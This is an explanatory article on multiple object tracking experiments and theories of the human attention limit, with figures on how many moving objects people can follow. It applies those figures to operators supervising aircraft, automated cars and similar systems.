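# Multiple object tracking and the limits of human attention in supervising automated systems

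## What is multiple object tracking, and why compare it with watching machines?

Multiple object tracking is a laboratory task in which a person follows several marked objects as they move among others that look exactly the same. Psychologists use it to study visual attention over time, especially how many moving objects a person can track at once. Pylyshyn and Storm introduced the task in *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988). *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool*, which examines a commercial training product based on the task, counts more than 160 journal articles on multiple object tracking over the next 30 years.

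Researchers often introduce the task by comparing it with ordinary life. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track*, open with the examples of a busy highway, team sports and a parent watching children at a playground. *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* adds watching a film and walking through a crowd, and a research grant abstract on Grantome, a website of grant records, adds piloting a plane. These comparisons are reasons for doing the research, not findings from it, and most tracking experiments involve neither driving nor flying.

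The comparison matters more now that many people work by watching machines that act on their own. Pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch cars that steer, and some office workers watch AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whether a limit of about four moving discs tells us how many drones or agents one person can supervise depends on what a tracking trial measures.

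### One trial

Each trial in *Nicotinic Receptor Gene CHRNA4 Interacts with Processing Load in Attention*, a genetics study that used the task, began with twelve blue discs on a grey screen. Each disc was 0.7 degrees of visual angle across (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree). After half a second, between two and six discs turned red for two and a half seconds. These were the targets, which the participant had to follow, and the rest were distractors. The targets then turned blue again and looked the same as the distractors. Half a second later, all twelve discs began moving at 5.5 degrees per second, each changing direction at random about once a second and bouncing off the edges and its neighbours. After ten seconds they stopped. The participant clicked on the discs he or she took to be the targets and then learned how many were right.

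Other laboratories use the same basic procedure with different numbers. Motion usually lasts 5 to 10 seconds, according to *Target selection in Multiple Object Tracking*. The way a trial ends varies more. In *Effect of depth information on multiple-object tracking in three dimensions*, people followed three of six objects for five seconds. One object then turned red, and they pressed a button to say whether it had been one of the three.

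The way a trial ends affects how to interpret its score. Someone who has lost every target can still click on some of the right discs by chance. With six targets among twelve discs, random clicking finds three targets on average, but with two targets among twelve, it finds only a third of a target. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* used four targets among 8, 12 or 16 objects, so random clicking would have found an average of two targets in the smallest display and one in the largest. To avoid this problem, the experimenters replaced clicking with a different test. They pointed out two discs in turn, each as likely to be a target as a distractor, and asked whether each was a target. A random guess is then right half the time, however many objects are on the screen.

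### What Pylyshyn wanted to know

Pylyshyn started from a puzzle about early vision, not from driving or air traffic. Before a person can see that one thing is inside or above another, the visual system has to pick out both things and keep track of them while they or the eyes move. In the 1970s he proposed that it does this with a small number of internal pointers, which he called FINSTs, from "instantiation fingers". Each pointer stays with one object as it moves but carries no information about the object's colour or shape, much as a finger resting on something in the dark marks where it is without revealing what it is.

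That idea clashed with the common view that attention works like a single spotlight, which can move quickly but lights up one region at a time. On the pointer view, people should be able to follow several objects at once, even identical ones. This is why the task uses identical discs that move along random paths. Targets and distractors then differ only in their history, so a person who can still tell them apart at the end must have followed each target throughout.

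Pylyshyn and Storm's original procedure differed from the modern one. They showed seven students ten plus signs, one to five of which flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All the signs then moved for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. The experimenters ended any trial in which the eyes strayed more than two degrees. During the motion, one sign turned into a solid square for 83 milliseconds. The student had to press a key as fast as possible if that sign was a target and do nothing if it was not. Even with five targets, students caught 85.6% of the changes to targets.

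This result did not rule out the spotlight, because a fast one could visit each target in turn, record its position, and on the next visit select whatever object was nearest to that position. The second experiment therefore used a display on which that method would fail. Four targets moved among four distractors at an average of 7.6 degrees per second, changed course every 100 to 150 milliseconds, and always had another object within 1.5 degrees. The shortest route through all four targets averaged 34 degrees. Published estimates of how fast attention travels clustered around 20 milliseconds per degree, so one round would take about 680 milliseconds. In that time a target moves about five degrees along a twisting path, and the object nearest to its old position is quite likely the wrong one.

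Pylyshyn and Storm simulated this method on the same animations the participants saw. With the spotlight moving at 4 milliseconds per degree, the fastest speed in the literature, the simulation tracked fewer than 20% of targets, even when it extrapolated each target's motion. A more lenient simulation, at 20 milliseconds per degree, let the spotlight recover lost targets by luck and reached 39.8%. The eleven participants identified 87.1% of target flashes correctly.

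The experiment is stronger evidence against that particular spotlight than it is for pointers. People answered more slowly and made more mistakes as the number of targets rose, which we wouldn't expect if the pointers were effortless. Pylyshyn and Storm suggested that the pointers follow the targets, and that people then answer using a slower check of one object at a time. They conceded that a single limited resource, spread thinner over more targets, might also explain the data. Other researchers have since rejected the pointers, as the title *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* shows, and the Neurotracker review reports that it remains unclear whether tracking is one process or several working together. The task therefore isolates the ability to keep track of chosen objects by their history alone more cleanly than it isolates the mechanism behind that ability.

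### Correcting for guesses

A raw score mixes targets that a person followed with lucky guesses. For the version with one yes-or-no question at the end, a short piece of algebra separates them. Let *n* be the number of targets, *k* the number the person is still following when the motion stops, and *p* the proportion of correct answers. With probability *k*/*n* the person knows the answer. Otherwise the person guesses, and is right half the time. So

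*p* = *k*/*n* + ½(1 − *k*/*n*) = ½(1 + *k*/*n*)

and, solving for *k*,

*k* = *n*(2*p* − 1).

A person who is asked to follow four targets and answers correctly 87.5% of the time was following three of them, because 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 = 3. Someone who scored 50% was following none.

This is a case of a general correction for guessing, (*x* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *x* is the raw proportion correct and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* applies it, with *g* at one half, to people who had looked at 219 pictures, and estimates that they remembered 163. That implies a raw accuracy of about 87%, nearly the same as that of the person following three discs.

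The formula depends on some assumptions that real people may not meet:

- Tracking is all or nothing. A vague sense that a target went off to the left counts in the formula as a fraction of a target.
- A person who does not know guesses evenly, and never presses the wrong button through inattention.
- The person has enough targets to follow. In a four-target trial *k* cannot exceed four, even for someone who could have managed six.
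- The chance of knowing the answer is *k*/*n* whichever kind of object the experimenter points out.

The last of these is the shakiest. Suppose a person is following three of four targets and is asked about a distractor. They know only that it is not one of the three, so it might be the target they lost. If people always answer "not a target" when they are unsure, they are right on three quarters of the targets and on every distractor, which averages 87.5%, and the formula correctly returns three. If they guess at random instead, they are right on 87.5% of targets but only 50% of distractors. The average drops to 68.75% and the formula returns one and a half, though they are still following three discs. An experiment that reports errors on targets and distractors separately is therefore more informative than one that reports a single percentage.

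The correction for guessing depends on how people answer. In Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment, people pressed one of three keys to report whether a flash was on a target, a distractor or empty space, so a guess was right one time in three. Their score of 87.1% therefore corresponds to tracking about 3.2 targets out of four, whereas the same score on a yes-or-no question would mean just under three. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that people who followed three targets and guessed about the fourth would have scored only 78.6%.

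In *Multiple event monitoring*, people had to detect when one object in a group changed its state, and anyone who missed the change guessed which object it was. If someone monitors *K* of the *N* objects on the screen, the expected score is *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*) × 1/(*N* − *K*), which simplifies to (*K* + 1)/*N*. The estimate of *K* was 2.6 objects. Supervisors also wait for something to happen, so this figure may be closer to their situation than the usual four.

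### Two jobs

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which machines act and a person, called the operator, sets their goals, monitors them and intervenes when necessary.

Air traffic control is a familiar example, though a slightly loose one, since controllers direct pilots as well as machines. A controller who handles aircraft at cruising height watches a radar display of one block of airspace, where each aircraft appears as a symbol labeled with its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller has to keep the aircraft apart, commonly by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Pilots carry out the controller's instructions, often through an autopilot, while software projects the flight paths forward and raises an alert if two of them come too close. Much of the skill lies in seeing a conflict several minutes before it would happen.

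The driver of a partly automated car supervises one machine. The car keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road, remains responsible, and has to take over if the car gets something wrong. The car may give no warning, and often the driver has to notice that it has failed to do something, for example that it is not slowing down for a stationary lorry ahead.

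Both jobs require attention in three respects that are easy to confuse: how many things the operator must keep up with at once, how long the operator must watch, and readiness, meaning how quickly and how well the operator can act when action is needed.

A tracking trial measures how many things a person can follow for a few seconds, which has little bearing on how long someone can keep watching. Pylyshyn and Storm's first experiment gave each student 500 trials, at most about two hours of motion in all, but the students started every trial themselves and a target flashed in each one. A controller or a driver may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong, and people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them, or respond more slowly, as time goes on. Tracking trials also have little bearing on how ready someone is to take over. In the modern version, participants answer after everything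 has stopped. The original version timed a key press, but it was a single press that the student had been waiting to make. A driver who takes over has to work out what is wrong, get hands and feet in place, choose between braking and steering, and then do it at speed.

Even the limit on how many objects people can track applies only partly to supervising machines. Tracking is hard because the discs are identical, so a lost target cannot be recovered. An air traffic controller who loses track of an aircraft can read its label, which is one reason a controller can be responsible for a dozen aircraft, far more than most people can follow in the laboratory. Holcombe (2023) points out in *Attending to Moving Objects* that the laboratory limit also varies with the display. A driver supervising an automated car has only one car to watch, so the limit on number doesn't apply, but the driver can still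 fail to notice that the car is not braking.

Parts of both jobs resemble tracking. A driver about to change lanes may need to keep track of a cyclist, a van and a merging car while glancing between mirrors, and a controller may follow a cluster of converging aircraft without rereading the labels each time. People who track well may therefore also supervise well, or the same things may overload a person in both tasks. To find out, researchers have to test the same people on both, using a supervision task that runs long enough, and in which the automation fails rarely enough, to resemble the job.

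## How many moving objects can a person track, and what sets the limit?

People can track about four moving objects on the displays that most laboratories use. On other displays, the same people can track eight, or only one. Researchers agree on these results but disagree about the cause, which matters when applying the number to a radar screen. If people have a fixed number of mental pointers for following objects, spreading the objects out will not help, but if crowding sets the limit, it will.

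### Four pointers

The fixed-slot account grew out of Pylyshyn and Storm's proposal that people track objects with pointers rather than a scanning spotlight of attention. It holds that a person has about four pointers, that each stays on its object independently of the others, and that a fifth object gets no pointer. Scimeca and Franconeri (2014), in *Selecting and tracking multiple objects*, report that the first tracking studies found a limit of four or five targets. Similar limits also appeared in other tests of attention and memory, so a built-in number seemed plausible.

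The case against the spotlight rests on the assumption that attention travels like a beam and takes longer to cover longer distances. Alvarez and Franconeri point out that attention might instead jump, taking the same time whatever the distance. If each jump takes 50 milliseconds, a round of four targets takes 200 milliseconds. In that time, a target in Pylyshyn and Storm's display moves about 1.5 degrees, compared with about five degrees during a round of the beam they simulated. A jumping spotlight would still lose some targets, but far fewer, so their 1988 experiment is stronger evidence against a slow spotlight than a fast one.

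The slot account can be tested without settling that question. If the pointers are independent, the top speed at which one pointer can follow a disc should be the same whether or not the other three are in use. The fastest speed at which people can track should therefore stay constant from one target to four, then drop.

### Eight slow discs or one fast one

Alvarez and Franconeri measured how the highest speed at which people could track targets depended on the number of targets. Each display held 16 circles that steered away from one another and stayed at least four degrees apart, centre to centre. One to eight of them, the targets, began red, and the rest were green. Participants pressed a key to turn the targets green, then sped the circles up with the arrow keys until they could no longer follow the targets. They then slowed the circles down, pressed another key to reveal the targets,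 and tried again. After a few rounds, they settled on the highest speed at which they could follow every target perfectly for about five seconds. Each participant did this three times for each number of targets.

People may misjudge their own limits, so the experimenters tested the chosen speeds in a second session. Participants tracked targets for six seconds at those speeds, then said whether one circle, highlighted in red, had been a target. They were right about 94% of the time, with no reliable difference between one target and eight. The experimenters analysed twelve of the fourteen participants, excluding two whose error rates were far above the rest.

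The line was not flat anywhere. Going from one target to two cut the top speed by 30%, and each further target cut it again, all the way to eight. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of targets, the average speeds fell almost exactly on a straight line (*r*² = .996), which reached zero at about eight targets. If *v*(1) is the top speed for a single target, a line of that shape is

*v*(*n*) = *v*(1) × (1 − log₂*n* / 3).

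Each doubling of the number of targets then lowers the top tracking speed by a third of the single-target speed. The formula gives a 33% loss for the second target, close to the measured 30%, and a top speed for four targets of about a third of the speed for one. The figure of "about four" targets therefore applies to moderate speeds.

The top speed at which people can track objects falls with each object added from one to four, which is hard to explain if the only limit is a fixed set of four pointers. The decline also does not change abruptly at four. A hybrid model, in which a fixed number of pointers share a common supply of attention, would allow the early declines, but it should also produce a sudden breakdown once the pointers run out. Alvarez and Franconeri found no such breakdown. They concede that they cannot rule out every hybrid, but argue that in any hybrid the shared supply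 would have to account for most of the limit.

People could still follow one target at the speed where they failed with two, so the difficulty of seeing fast discs cannot explain the result either. They ran short of something the second target needed. The flexible-resource account holds that this is attention, which comes from one supply shared among all the targets, so each gets less as their number grows.

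The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants who could not follow a given number of targets had to set the speed to zero, so some of the settings for eight targets may reflect memory for stationary circles. The experimenters also asked people to keep their eyes on a central cross but did not check that they did. Anyone who followed a single target with their eyes would have raised the one-target speed and exaggerated the drop when a second target was added. Srivastava and Vul (2016) found the same general pattern with a stricter method in *Attention Modulates Spatial Precision in Multiple-Object Tracking*. A computer adjusted the speed according to each person's right and wrong answers, so nobody had to judge their own limit. Among 14 people, top speed again fell as targets were added, although these participants could also move their eyes.

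### Is it only crowding?

Alvarez and Franconeri's second experiment showed that spacing matters as well. Twelve people followed four of eight circles for twelve seconds and then clicked on the four they thought were targets. Clicking needs a different correction for guessing from the yes-or-no question. Someone who is following *C* of *n* targets among *m* objects clicks on those *C* and spreads the remaining *n* − *C* clicks over the *m* − *C* objects left, of which *n* − *C* are targets. The expected number of correct clicks is

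*C* + (*n* − *C*)² / (*m* − *C*).

A person who follows three of four targets among eight objects gets 3 + 1/5 = 3.2 right, or 80%.

With this correction, the experimenters estimated that people could track about 3.6 slow circles when the circles stayed well apart and 3.3 when they could come within 0.67 degrees of each other. At twice the speed, the same change in spacing reduced the number from 3.5 to 2.4. Alvarez and Franconeri suggest that attention selects a region around each target, and that this region grows with more targets or faster motion until it includes a distractor.

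Franconeri later argued that spacing alone explains the limit on tracking. In the spatial interference account, set out by Scimeca and Franconeri, the brain marks each target with a spot of activity on a map of the visual field, and spots that lie close together merge or suppress one another. Extra targets make tracking harder because they crowd the same field. Speed makes it harder only because a faster disc meets more neighbours in the same time.

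Franconeri's laboratory tested the claim about speed by varying how fast discs moved while keeping the distance they travelled constant. People followed one disc in each of six pairs, and the two discs of a pair circled a common centre. The discs made three turns in either six seconds or two, so the faster discs moved at three times the speed but had the same opportunities to meet. People scored about 74% at both speeds, and guessing would have given 50%. Scores fell with distance, from 92% after one turn to 61% after nine.

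In a second experiment, people did score about seven percentage points lower with the fastest discs than with slower discs that had travelled equally far. The experimenters attributed this to a limit on how fast any single disc can move and still be tracked, since a fast disc moves further during a blink, for example. When they asked people to follow only two targets, on opposite sides of the screen, a similar increase in speed still lowered scores by 11 points. Feria replied in 2013 that speed affects tracking independently of the number of close encounters, a result that *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* cites among the evidence that speed itself adds to the demands of tracking. This result counts against the claim that speed matters only through close encounters, but it is compatible with a milder version in which each disc has a speed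 limit regardless of the number of targets.

Refuting the milder version requires showing that a second target lowers the speed limit for the first even when the two are too far apart to interfere. Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, showed this with four discs that circled the point on which participants fixed their gaze. Two discs sat opposite each other on an inner ring, two degrees from the centre, and two on an outer ring. In the widest display, the outer ring was nine degrees from the centre, and so seven degrees from the inner ring. Crowding normally reaches about half as far as an object's distance from the centre of gaze, so a disc on that outer ring should suffer only from neighbours within about 4.5 degrees. Participants followed either one disc or one on each ring for three to four seconds, then clicked on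 a target.

Holcombe and Chen defined the speed limit as the rotation rate at which people were right 68% of the time. For a single target, the limit was a little under two revolutions per second. Adding a second target lowered it by an average of 0.46 revolutions per second. This drop was no smaller when the rings were seven degrees apart than when they were two degrees apart, whereas interference should fade with distance.

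They also calculated how accurate people would be if they could follow only one disc and had to guess about the other. Half the time, the experimenter would ask about the disc they followed, and they would be right with the one-target accuracy *f*. The other half, they would be right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy would then be (*f* + 0.5)/2, which cannot exceed 75% and reaches 68% at the speed where *f* is 86%. At low speeds people did much better than this, so they were clearly following both discs. At high speeds their limit was about what the formula gives, so a single disc that moves fast enough seems to use up all of a person's tracking capacity.

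In a second experiment, Holcombe and Chen used Franconeri's method and made the discs travel 3.6 revolutions at every speed. They also tracked people's eyes and discarded trials in which the gaze strayed. The speed limit was 1.63 revolutions per second for one target and 1.14 for two. The two-target limit was lower than the formula predicts for someone who follows one disc and ignores the other, perhaps because people split their attention between the two and had too little for either.

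Each of these experiments had six participants, and two participants in the first were the experimenters. Without them, adding a second target still significantly impaired tracking in the widely spaced display and in the constant-distance experiment. I would give these experiments more weight than their size suggests, because the effect appeared in every participant.

The fixed-slot account might explain the drop in performance by supposing that a person with four pointers and one target puts several pointers on it. Holcombe and Chen calculate that, if the pointers are independent, this would help too little to explain so large a drop, because the spare pointers would only supply extra chances of success. Scimeca and Franconeri suggest that interference might reach across a whole side of the visual field, so that each additional spot of activity weakens all the others. That would fit the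 data, but interference that doesn't depend on distance is hard to distinguish from a shared resource.

### A limit in time

With Holcombe and Chen's discs, the speed limit for tracking one target rose from 25 degrees per second across the screen on a ring close to the centre to 98 on the widest ring, but in revolutions per second it barely changed, from 2.0 to 1.74. Distance covered per second therefore describes the limit poorly. The time between one disc passing a point and the next disc arriving there may describe it better.

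The same two researchers tested this in 2013 by varying both the number of discs on each ring and how fast they turned. If nine discs turn at one revolution per second, nine pass any given point each second. Scimeca and Franconeri report that people could follow one target at up to about seven passes per second, two at up to four, and three at up to 2.6. With one target, a person can tell it from the disc behind if they pass about 140 milliseconds apart, but with three targets the gap has to be nearly 400 milliseconds. On a ring of nine discs, the three-target limit allows only about 0.3 revolutions per second. Crowding in space cannot easily explain the longer gap, but Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013), in *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, list less precision about when an object was where as one possible effect of each target getting a smaller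 share of attention.

The three figures are close to seven divided by the number of targets, which gives 7, 3.5 and 2.3 for one, two and three targets. A single spotlight of attention that moved from target to target would produce this pattern, because it would visit each of two targets half as often as it would visit one. Scimeca and Franconeri describe other evidence for turn-taking. When people watched two places for a brief flash, their success at each place rose and fell about four times a second, and the two rhythms alternated, as if attention made eight visits a second in all. Holcombe and Chen accept that turn-taking would explain their results very well, but they lean towards parallel tracking because other experiments count against turn-taking. A faster version of the spotlight that Pylyshyn and Storm set out to refute is still possible.

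### Left and right

How many targets a person can track also depends on where they are. Alvarez and Cavanagh found in 2005 that a second target impaired tracking much more when it was in the same hemifield (the left or right half of the visual field) as the first than when it was in the opposite one. Each half of the brain handles the opposite hemifield, so each might have its own supply of attention. Spatial interference can also explain the finding, because crowding is weaker across the midline and the objects in the study could come very close together.

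Holcombe and Chen therefore repeated the comparison with pairs of discs spaced too widely to crowd each other. For eight participants, adding a second target lowered the speed limit more when both targets were on the same side of the visual field. When participants tracked only one target, the position of the other pair made little difference. The limit was 1.69 revolutions per second with that pair on the same side and 1.71 with it on the opposite side. Chen and colleagues then found that extra targets on the same side lowered the speed limit, while extra targets on the opposite side did not significantly affect it. At slow speeds, even a second target on the same side made little difference.

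The separation between the two sides of the visual field may be incomplete. In a further test by Holcombe and Chen, adding a second target on the other side lowered the limit from 1.98 to 1.85 revolutions per second. With only six people tested, this drop could have been chance or a real but modest effect. Holcombe concludes in his later book that each hemifield has its own limit on tracking positions. If so, people may be able to follow four targets in a typical experiment only when some are on each side.

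This is harder to apply to a monitoring job because left and right here are relative to where the eyes point. The experimenters had people look steadily at the centre, but an operator who looks from one corner of a screen to another keeps changing which objects fall on which side.

### Tracking as guessing well

Critics of the flexible-resource account complain that nobody has said what the resource is. One answer treats tracking as inference. The visual system receives slightly blurred positions and has to decide which of the discs it sees now is the one it was following a moment ago. Vul and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2009, and Srivastava and Vul developed it further.

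One model of tracking gives each object a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts where the object will be next and combines that prediction with an imprecise measurement of its position. The model loses a target when a distractor comes so close that the two swap labels. This accounts for much of the difficulty of tracking without any special limit on attention, since fast objects are harder to predict and objects near each other are easier to confuse.

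The cost of adding targets does not follow from it. Srivastava and Vul found that an ideal observer with unlimited attention could not reproduce the way people's top speed falls as targets are added. They therefore gave the model a fixed number of units of attention to divide among the objects, and made the risk of a swap depend on them:

risk of confusion = exp(−*K* × *a* × *d*),

where *a* is the attention an object has, *d* its distance from the nearest object it could swap with, and *K* a constant. The risk stays the same as long as *a* × *d* does, so an object with half the attention needs twice the clearance. If the supply is split evenly among *n* targets, the clearance each one needs grows in proportion to *n*. Spacing and number are then two sides of one limit. In the full model the split is uneven, and a target in danger gets more units at the expense of the rest.

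Srivastava and Vul also tested whether their model failed on the same trials as people. To estimate how predictable human errors are, they had 22 students track the same 150 displays and used half the group to predict the other half. With the accuracy of those predictions as a ceiling, the model closed nearly half the gap between a version that could not move attention and the ceiling. This is good evidence that particular moments in a display, such as a near miss between a target and a distractor, cause many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that attention works as the equation describes, because Srivastava and Vul chose some of the model's settings by searching for values that worked.

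### What attention does when the discs speed up

If the speed and number of discs both use up the same supply of attention, then each target might get less attention when the discs move faster. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (2026) tested this with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When a disc flickers ten times a second, visual areas of the brain respond ten times a second, and the response grows if the person attends to the disc. The experimenters made the targets flicker at one rate and the distractors at another, so they could measure the response to each while people tracked. The difference between the two responses measures how strongly attention favours the targets.

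In the first experiment, seventeen people followed four of eight discs for four seconds. They identified all four targets on 97% of trials at 3.8 degrees per second, 90% at 7.6, and 82% at a little over ten. The gap between the brain's responses to targets and distractors did not shrink reliably as speed increased. The gap was clearest at electrodes towards the sides of the head, where the response averaged about 1.13 for targets and 0.87 for distractors, on a scale where the overall mean is one. The second experiment added distractors instead of speed. The accuracy of its 41 participants fell from 86% with 8 discs to 81% with 12 and 77% with 16, while the gap at the side electrodes grew slightly.

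Adding targets, by contrast, weakens the brain's preference for each one, as the same laboratory had found in 2022. The strength of that preference on a given trial predicts whether the person will succeed. The experimenters compare attention to glue that holds each target in place. More targets spread the glue thinner, while faster or more crowded discs pull harder on the same amount of glue.

I read this as refining the flexible-resource account more than undermining it. If people always use all their attention for tracking, each of four targets gets a quarter of it at any speed, and speed changes only whether a quarter is enough. Holcombe and Chen suggested this in 2011 when they discussed a brain-imaging study in which activity rose from one target to two but not with speed. The EEG result counts against any version in which the display itself draws attention away from the targets. It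 is weaker evidence about how people lose track, since the experimenters analysed only the trials on which people succeeded. The experiment also produced no evidence that crowding is the sole cause, because if it were, the number of targets should affect the signal only through spacing.

### Four discs as one shape

People may also get around the limit by treating several targets as one object. Yantis proposed in 1992 that they see the targets as corners of an invisible polygon that changes shape as it moves, and he found that accuracy improved when people could group the targets this way. Scimeca and Franconeri noted in 2014 that this could also explain the other limits, because a polygon with more corners is harder to remember and one that changes quickly is harder to update. Few people had tested the idea by then.

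Merkel, Merkel and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-transitions of a morphing illusory contour can be decoded during multiple-object tracking*, looked for EEG signs of the polygon formed by the tracked targets. Thirty-eight people followed four of eight squares for four seconds. The experimenters never drew or mentioned a polygon, but they calculated the shortest closed path through the four targets at every moment and noted when it changed in kind, for example when a corner caved inwards or the path began to join the corners in a different order. About a tenth of a second after such a change, the signal over the back of the head shifted. Nothing comparable happened when the polygon formed by the four distractors changed.

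The behavioural results were consistent with this. At the end of each trial, four squares lit up and people had to say whether all four were targets. They made more errors as the number of targets among the four rose to three, but fewer when all four were targets, as though they recognised the complete set.

Merkel and colleagues conclude that this kind of grouping is crucial to tracking. Their EEG recordings show that the brain registers the shape of the target group, and the comparison with distractors rules out a simple response to the pattern on the screen. But EEG can't show whether people would track worse without the shape. Grouping works only if the objects move in a way that keeps the shape manageable.

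### People differ

All these figures are averages, and capacity varies a great deal between individuals (Oksama and Hyönä, 2004, cited in Alvarez and Franconeri). The fixed-slot account can explain this variation if some people have more pointers than others. It has more trouble explaining why the same person can follow more targets by grouping them, since a strategy should not create more pointers.

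People differ more in how well they track objects when the display is harder. In the EEG experiment on speed, the standard deviation between participants was four percentage points at the two slower speeds and twelve at the fastest. Nearly everybody does well on an easy display, so scores on it don't distinguish good trackers from poor ones.

The published averages probably also overstate how well the general population can track objects. Alvarez and Franconeri dropped two of fourteen people for making too many errors. Franconeri's laboratory dropped eight of 47 who could not reach 75% in the easiest condition. The two EEG experiments on speed and distractors excluded twelve participants who had too few usable trials, partly because of wrong answers. Holcombe and Chen's participants were practised observers, and most participants in the other studies were students. There were good reasons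 for each exclusion, but a manager who plans for four objects per operator is relying on averages that leave out the weakest trackers.

### What each account predicts for a monitoring display

If an operator must track several moving symbols without relying on labels, the three main accounts of the tracking limit lead to different predictions about what happens when the display changes.

| Account | One more object to follow | The same objects, moving faster | The same objects, further apart |
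|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | No cost up to about four, after which the operator loses the extra object | No change in the number, until a disc outruns its pointer | No gain in the number |
| Flexible resource | Every addition makes all the others easier to lose | The operator can follow fewer | A gain, because a smaller share of attention is enough |
| Spatial interference | A cost only if it brings objects closer together | A cost only through more close encounters | A gain, in principle for any number of objects |

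The evidence favours the account in the middle row, though the one in the bottom row also has considerable support. An operator who already follows three objects will track them less well when a fourth is added, even on a spacious screen, and the loss is greater if the objects are fast. Removing one object should make all the others easier to track. Spacing matters too, but a bigger screen may not reduce crowding. Crowding depends on the gap between objects relative to their distance from the centre of gaze, and enlarging the picture increases both in proportion.

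Three predictions follow from the other findings. Objects that follow one another closely along the same path, such as cars in a lane, should be hard to keep apart even if the lane is clear on both sides. An operator looking at the middle of the screen should find it easier to track two objects on each side than four on one side. Drones flying in formation should be easier to follow than the same number flying independently. These predictions are about tracking positions, and the limit is lower when the operator must also remember which object is which.

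Speed may matter less on a radar display than in the laboratory. On a screen that shows 200 nautical miles of airspace and fills 30 degrees of the controller's view, an airliner at 450 knots moves about 0.02 degrees per second, some 350 times slower than the slow circles in Alvarez and Franconeri's spacing experiment. At that pace, speed hardly limits tracking, but crowding does. Two aircraft at the minimum separation of five miles are only 0.75 degrees apart, and by the usual rule they would crowd each other whenever the controller looked more than about 1.5 degrees away from them. A camera view of a busy junction is closer to laboratory conditions, since vehicles cross several degrees in a second and pass close to one another, and an operator watching it might struggle to track more than three.

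## What do people know about the objects they are tracking?

An air traffic controller has to know which aircraft is which, how high each one is flying and what instruction its pilot last received. The experiments described so far asked people only where the targets were. A person who mixes up two targets halfway through a standard trial still gets full marks, because the trial doesn't test which target is which. A controller who mixes up two converging aircraft may tell the wrong one to descend. In what psychologists call identity tracking, people must follow objects and also know which one is which. They can track fewer objects this way than when they only have to know where the targets are.

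### Following targets without knowing which is which

Pylyshyn reasoned that if the visual system follows each target separately throughout a trial, people should also know which target was which. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), he gave each target an identity at the start of the trial, either by putting a number inside the disc or by starting it in a different corner of the screen. People followed the targets successfully but were poor at recalling which was which, especially when the identity was a number.

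Participants tended to lose track of which target was which when objects came close together, and more often when two targets met than when a target met a distractor. Distance alone would not explain that difference. Pylyshyn and Leonard had reported in 2003 that people suppress distractors, which may make it harder to mistake one for a target. Pylyshyn also speculated that the visual system gives each target a separate name, but that people cannot consciously report these names. That would reconcile his theory with the results, but an operator would be unable to use such names.

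### Where is the zebra?

Pylyshyn's discs looked alike once they were moving, but most things that operators watch look different from one another. *Tracking unique objects* (Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues, 2007) used eight cartoon animals that stayed different throughout. The animals moved around a screen with 20 cartoon cactuses, and four blinked at the start to mark them as targets. Every 1.3 seconds, each animal reached a cactus and set off for another. After 10 to 15 of these moves, the cactuses jumped in front of the animals and hid them. Participants then either clicked on the cactuses that hid the four targets or answered a question about one target, such as where the zebra was.

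The question about a single animal needs its own correction for guessing. A person who knows where *k* of the four targets are will know the answer with probability *k*/4, and otherwise has to guess among the 20 − *k* cactuses that are left:

*p* = *k*/4 + (1 − *k*/4) × 1/(20 − *k*).

In the first experiment, people could locate an estimated 2.9 targets when asked for all of them, but only 1.6 when asked for a particular target. When the same four animals were the targets on every trial, the estimates rose to 3.4 and 2.1. The gap was about as large when people didn't know which question was coming (3.4 and 2.2), so it didn't arise because people ignored identities when they knew they wouldn't be asked about them. When all eight animals were targets, people could locate 5.8 of them, but only 2.6 by name.

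Even the lower figures may be too high. The formula assumes that a person who does not know where the zebra is guesses among all the remaining cactuses, but that person may still be following targets without knowing which animal each one is, and would do better to guess among those. Accuracy then follows the formula given earlier for event monitoring, so someone who knows *K* of the four by name is right with probability (*K* + 1)/4. In the second experiment people were right 56% of the time, which gives a *K* of about 1.2 instead of 2.1. The true figure is probably between these two, because 26% of clicks landed on a distractor or an empty cactus, which shows that people did not always guess this way.

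People keep track of objects' positions more easily when the objects look different from one another. Ten people could follow 3.1 targets on average when all eight animals were different and 2.5 when all eight were the same. The advantage disappeared when each target looked the same as one of the distractors. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people who lose a target, such as a zebra, find it again by looking for that animal, much as a controller can find a lost aircraft by its label.

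Estimates of how many identities people can track differ between laboratories. Pinto, Scholte and Lamme (2012), in *Tracking Moving Identities*, list estimates as low as zero from Pylyshyn's experiments, almost two from Horowitz's, and about three from their own earlier work.

### "What" competes with "where"

In Horowitz's 2007 experiments, people located targets equally well whether or not they might have to name one, which suggested separate systems for positions and identities. Horowitz's laboratory later repeated the comparison with harder displays and reached a different conclusion. Eight people followed four of eight cartoon animals for three to seven seconds. The animals stayed still or moved at about 7, 14 or 21 degrees per second. In some blocks of trials, people clicked on all the targets in any order. In others, they clicked on each target as the computer named it, and each click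 was scored for both location and identity. If the computer named the kangaroo and a person clicked on the gorilla, which was also a target, the click counted as right for location but wrong for identity.

Having to know the animals' names did not affect how well people tracked their locations when the animals were still or slow. At the two higher speeds, it made people worse at knowing where the targets were, regardless of which was which. In a second experiment at 14 degrees per second, this happened with four targets but not with two or three. When the experimenters asked people to put locations first, having to know the names no longer made them worse at tracking locations, but they could identify fewer targets. This fits the idea that both tasks draw on one supply of attention that people can divide as they choose. Each experiment had only eight participants per group, but having to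 know the names made people worse at tracking locations in all four experiments that gave no instructions about priorities.

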